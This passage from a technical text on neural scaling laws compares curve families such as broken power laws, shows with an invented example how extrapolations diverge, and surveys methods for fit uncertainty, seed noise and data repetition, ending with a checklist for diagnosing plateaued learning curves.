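| Broken power law | 4.06 | 9.98 | 4.68 |
| Bayesian method of Lee and colleagues | 2.80 | 2.71 | 3.35 |

On the image curves, the broken power law beats the simpler form on most tasks but is barely ahead overall, because some of its errors are large. On the language-model curves, it does worse than a pure power law. It clearly beats the other formulas only where the curves turn. In all three papers, the proposed method came out best overall. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the two older forms is more neutral because neither form is their own.

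No formula can predict a break that lies well beyond the data used to fit it. Caballero and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained to add four-digit numbers. The error began to drop steeply at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the later part of the curve only after including runs with at least 720, even though each point averaged more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, the fit still needed points up to about 415.

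### Four curves through the same four points

Suppose a developer measures errors of 0.500, 0.450, 0.410 and 0.378 with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of pre-training data. A power law with a floor fits these invented numbers exactly:

error = 0.25 + 0.25 · x^−0.322

A pure power law, 0.497 · x^−0.135, and a straight line in log₁₀ x, 0.495 − 0.135 · log₁₀ x, both fit to within 0.01. In the last column, the first formula has a break at 100 units, where the exponent changes from 0.322 to −0.322 (f₁ = 0.2).

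| Units of data | Power law with a floor | Pure power law | Straight line in log data | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.410 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.378 |
| 16 | 0.352 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.352 |
| 64 | 0.316 | 0.284 | 0.252 | 0.316 |
| 1,024 | 0.277 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.370 |

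At 1,024 units of data, the curves predict errors ranging from 0.09 to 0.37. If the developer needs an error of 0.30, the data required is about 28 units under the straight line, 43 under the pure power law, and 148 under the power law with a floor. The broken power law never reaches 0.30 because its lowest error is 0.31.

Both the pure power law and the straight line are too low at the first and last measurements and too high at the middle two, which suggests that the true curve bends more than they do. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for such trends before using a fit to plan a larger run. But the errors here are at most 0.005, so ordinary noise would hide them. The first four rows, and even the first six, also give no way to tell the first column of predictions from the last.

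Extrapolation also magnifies noise. *Small-Scale Experiments* points out that the forecast from a straight-line fit is a weighted sum of the measurements. In this example, the weights for the forecast at 1,024 units are −2.3, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.8. If the error measured at 8 units is 0.01 too high, the forecast is 0.028 too high.

### Good fits with bad forecasts

Real curves show the same ambiguity. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pre-trained a Vision Transformer on JFT and measured its error on ImageNet with ten labelled examples per class. Five power laws with floors and exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped. The law with an exponent of 0.24 best fitted the results with up to 500 million pre-training examples, but the one with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the results for 1 to 2 billion. They therefore argue that researchers should judge a law by how well it predicts results at larger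 sizes held out from the fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can diverge. They used the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which researchers usually fit by running a search from many starting points and keeping the best result. On four published sets of training runs, other constants gave curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training budget, the highest and lowest of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss.

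Part of that spread came from poor searches, which had left the fitting error 2% to 180% above its minimum. Better searching does not remove the problem, because on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a method that finds the whole range of curves that fit well. It divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the lowest fitting error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes where even that error is too high. The remaining curves give a band of forecasts to report instead of a single line.

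The choice of formula matters even for predicting loss. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to low-compute runs and tested them on 112 high-compute ones. A law that couples model size and data had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the additive law's error.

### Reporting uncertainty

A common way to estimate a forecast's margin of error is to refit the curve to random resamples of the measurements and report the spread of the resulting forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that this margin is too narrow because it covers uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of new results around it. The paper recommends conformal prediction, which bases the margin on past forecast errors. The developer fits the curve to results at smaller sizes, predicts the results already measured at larger sizes, and uses those errors to set the margin for the next forecast. This works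 only if future errors resemble past ones, so it would fail if the curve had a new break.

Lee and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts from assumptions about which curves are plausible and updates them with the measurements. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves and trained a transformer to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. Some of the curves fall steadily, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. Given the beginning of a new curve, the transformer produces a probability for each possible error at each larger size.

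This suits plateaus well, because a flat stretch can mean that learning has finished or has not yet begun, and a single fitted line can show only one of these possibilities. The stated probabilities also matched the observed frequencies more closely than the rival methods' probabilities did on language and double-descent curves, but not on image curves.

The assumptions limit what the method can predict. Lee and colleagues assumed that a falling curve keeps falling and that a rising one eventually turns down. In the double-descent tests, the method failed to predict the rise when it was given only the part of the curve before the rise. A developer worried about catastrophic overtraining also has to predict a rise from the earlier part of the curve, and has no guarantee that the error will come down again. Lee and colleagues also adjusted their artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones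 from various fields, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Seeds, updates and model size

A better fitting method cannot fix a curve whose points differ in more than the amount of data. The simplest such difference is random variation between training runs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published language models. They report that changing the random seed can shift the loss by up to 4%, and they consider a prediction error of about 4% the best developers can usually expect.

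Averaging over seeds reduces this noise slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and averaging four runs at each size only halves that. For laws that cover several model sizes, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends an approach that takes less compute: training at least five models of different sizes so that the fit averages out their individual variation. It also advises excluding the start of each run. Leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the prediction error for some model families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. This advice concerns loss before fine-tuning, and checkpoints can be less reliable for predicting results after fine-tuning.

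Training length can determine whether a larger dataset raises or lowers downstream accuracy. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, varied dataset size and training length separately on seven image collections. Their networks learned without labels by matching a second network's output for different views of the same image. With training fixed at 200 million images seen, a random 1.5% of a satellite collection gave downstream accuracy 3.11 points higher than the full 51 million images. On ImageNet, halving the dataset raised accuracy by 0.93 points with 20 million images seen, but lowered it by 4.65 points with 100 million.

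Barseghyan and colleagues tested three existing laws, none of which can represent a smaller dataset beating a larger one at the same training length. They added a term that combines the number of distinct images with the number of repeats, and fitted it to runs with at most 50 million images seen. The added term improved predictions for longer runs on three of the seven collections. Longer training on the same data could also lower accuracy. On the full satellite collection, it fell by 1.63 points between 50 and 400 million images seen.

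Model size is the other quantity to vary before concluding that the data is at fault. In the image experiments of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the larger model in each of three architecture families had a better exponent for pre-training data, so a curve from a small model can understate the value of more images. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the broken power law to model size, dataset size and training steps together, with a separate term for the harm from repeated data. They report that it extrapolates much better than earlier laws. But the formula has many more constants, so fitting it requires runs that vary all of its inputs.

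### Checks for a curve that has gone flat or turned down

Roughly in order of cost and usefulness, a developer can:

1. Check that the scores are not close to the ceiling or to guessing. A second metric, and the loss on the task, will show whether the pattern depends on the scoring.
2. Tune the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each pre-training size, and compare linear probes with full fine-tuning, since a probe score can fall on its own.
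3. Add fine-tuning data. If the plateau moves, a shortage of labelled examples was at least part of the cause.
4. Repeat pre-training, not just fine-tuning, with new seeds at the sizes on either side of the turn. If the scores scatter as widely as the supposed fall, there is not yet a fall to explain.
5. Give every size a complete learning-rate schedule, with separate runs or separate cooldowns, and compare different lengths of decay.
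6. Fix the number of updates and vary the number of distinct examples, then do the reverse. If only the second curve turns down, the cause is longer training or repetition, and new data may still help.
7. Train a larger model at the same data sizes. If its curve keeps improving, the smaller model was the limit.
8. Keep the amount of pre-training data fixed and change its sources. If more varied or better-matched data helps where more of the same did not, the mix is the problem.
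9. Fit several families to the smaller sizes, test them on the largest, and report the range of forecasts. If the range is too wide for a decision, measure one more size before paying for the full run.
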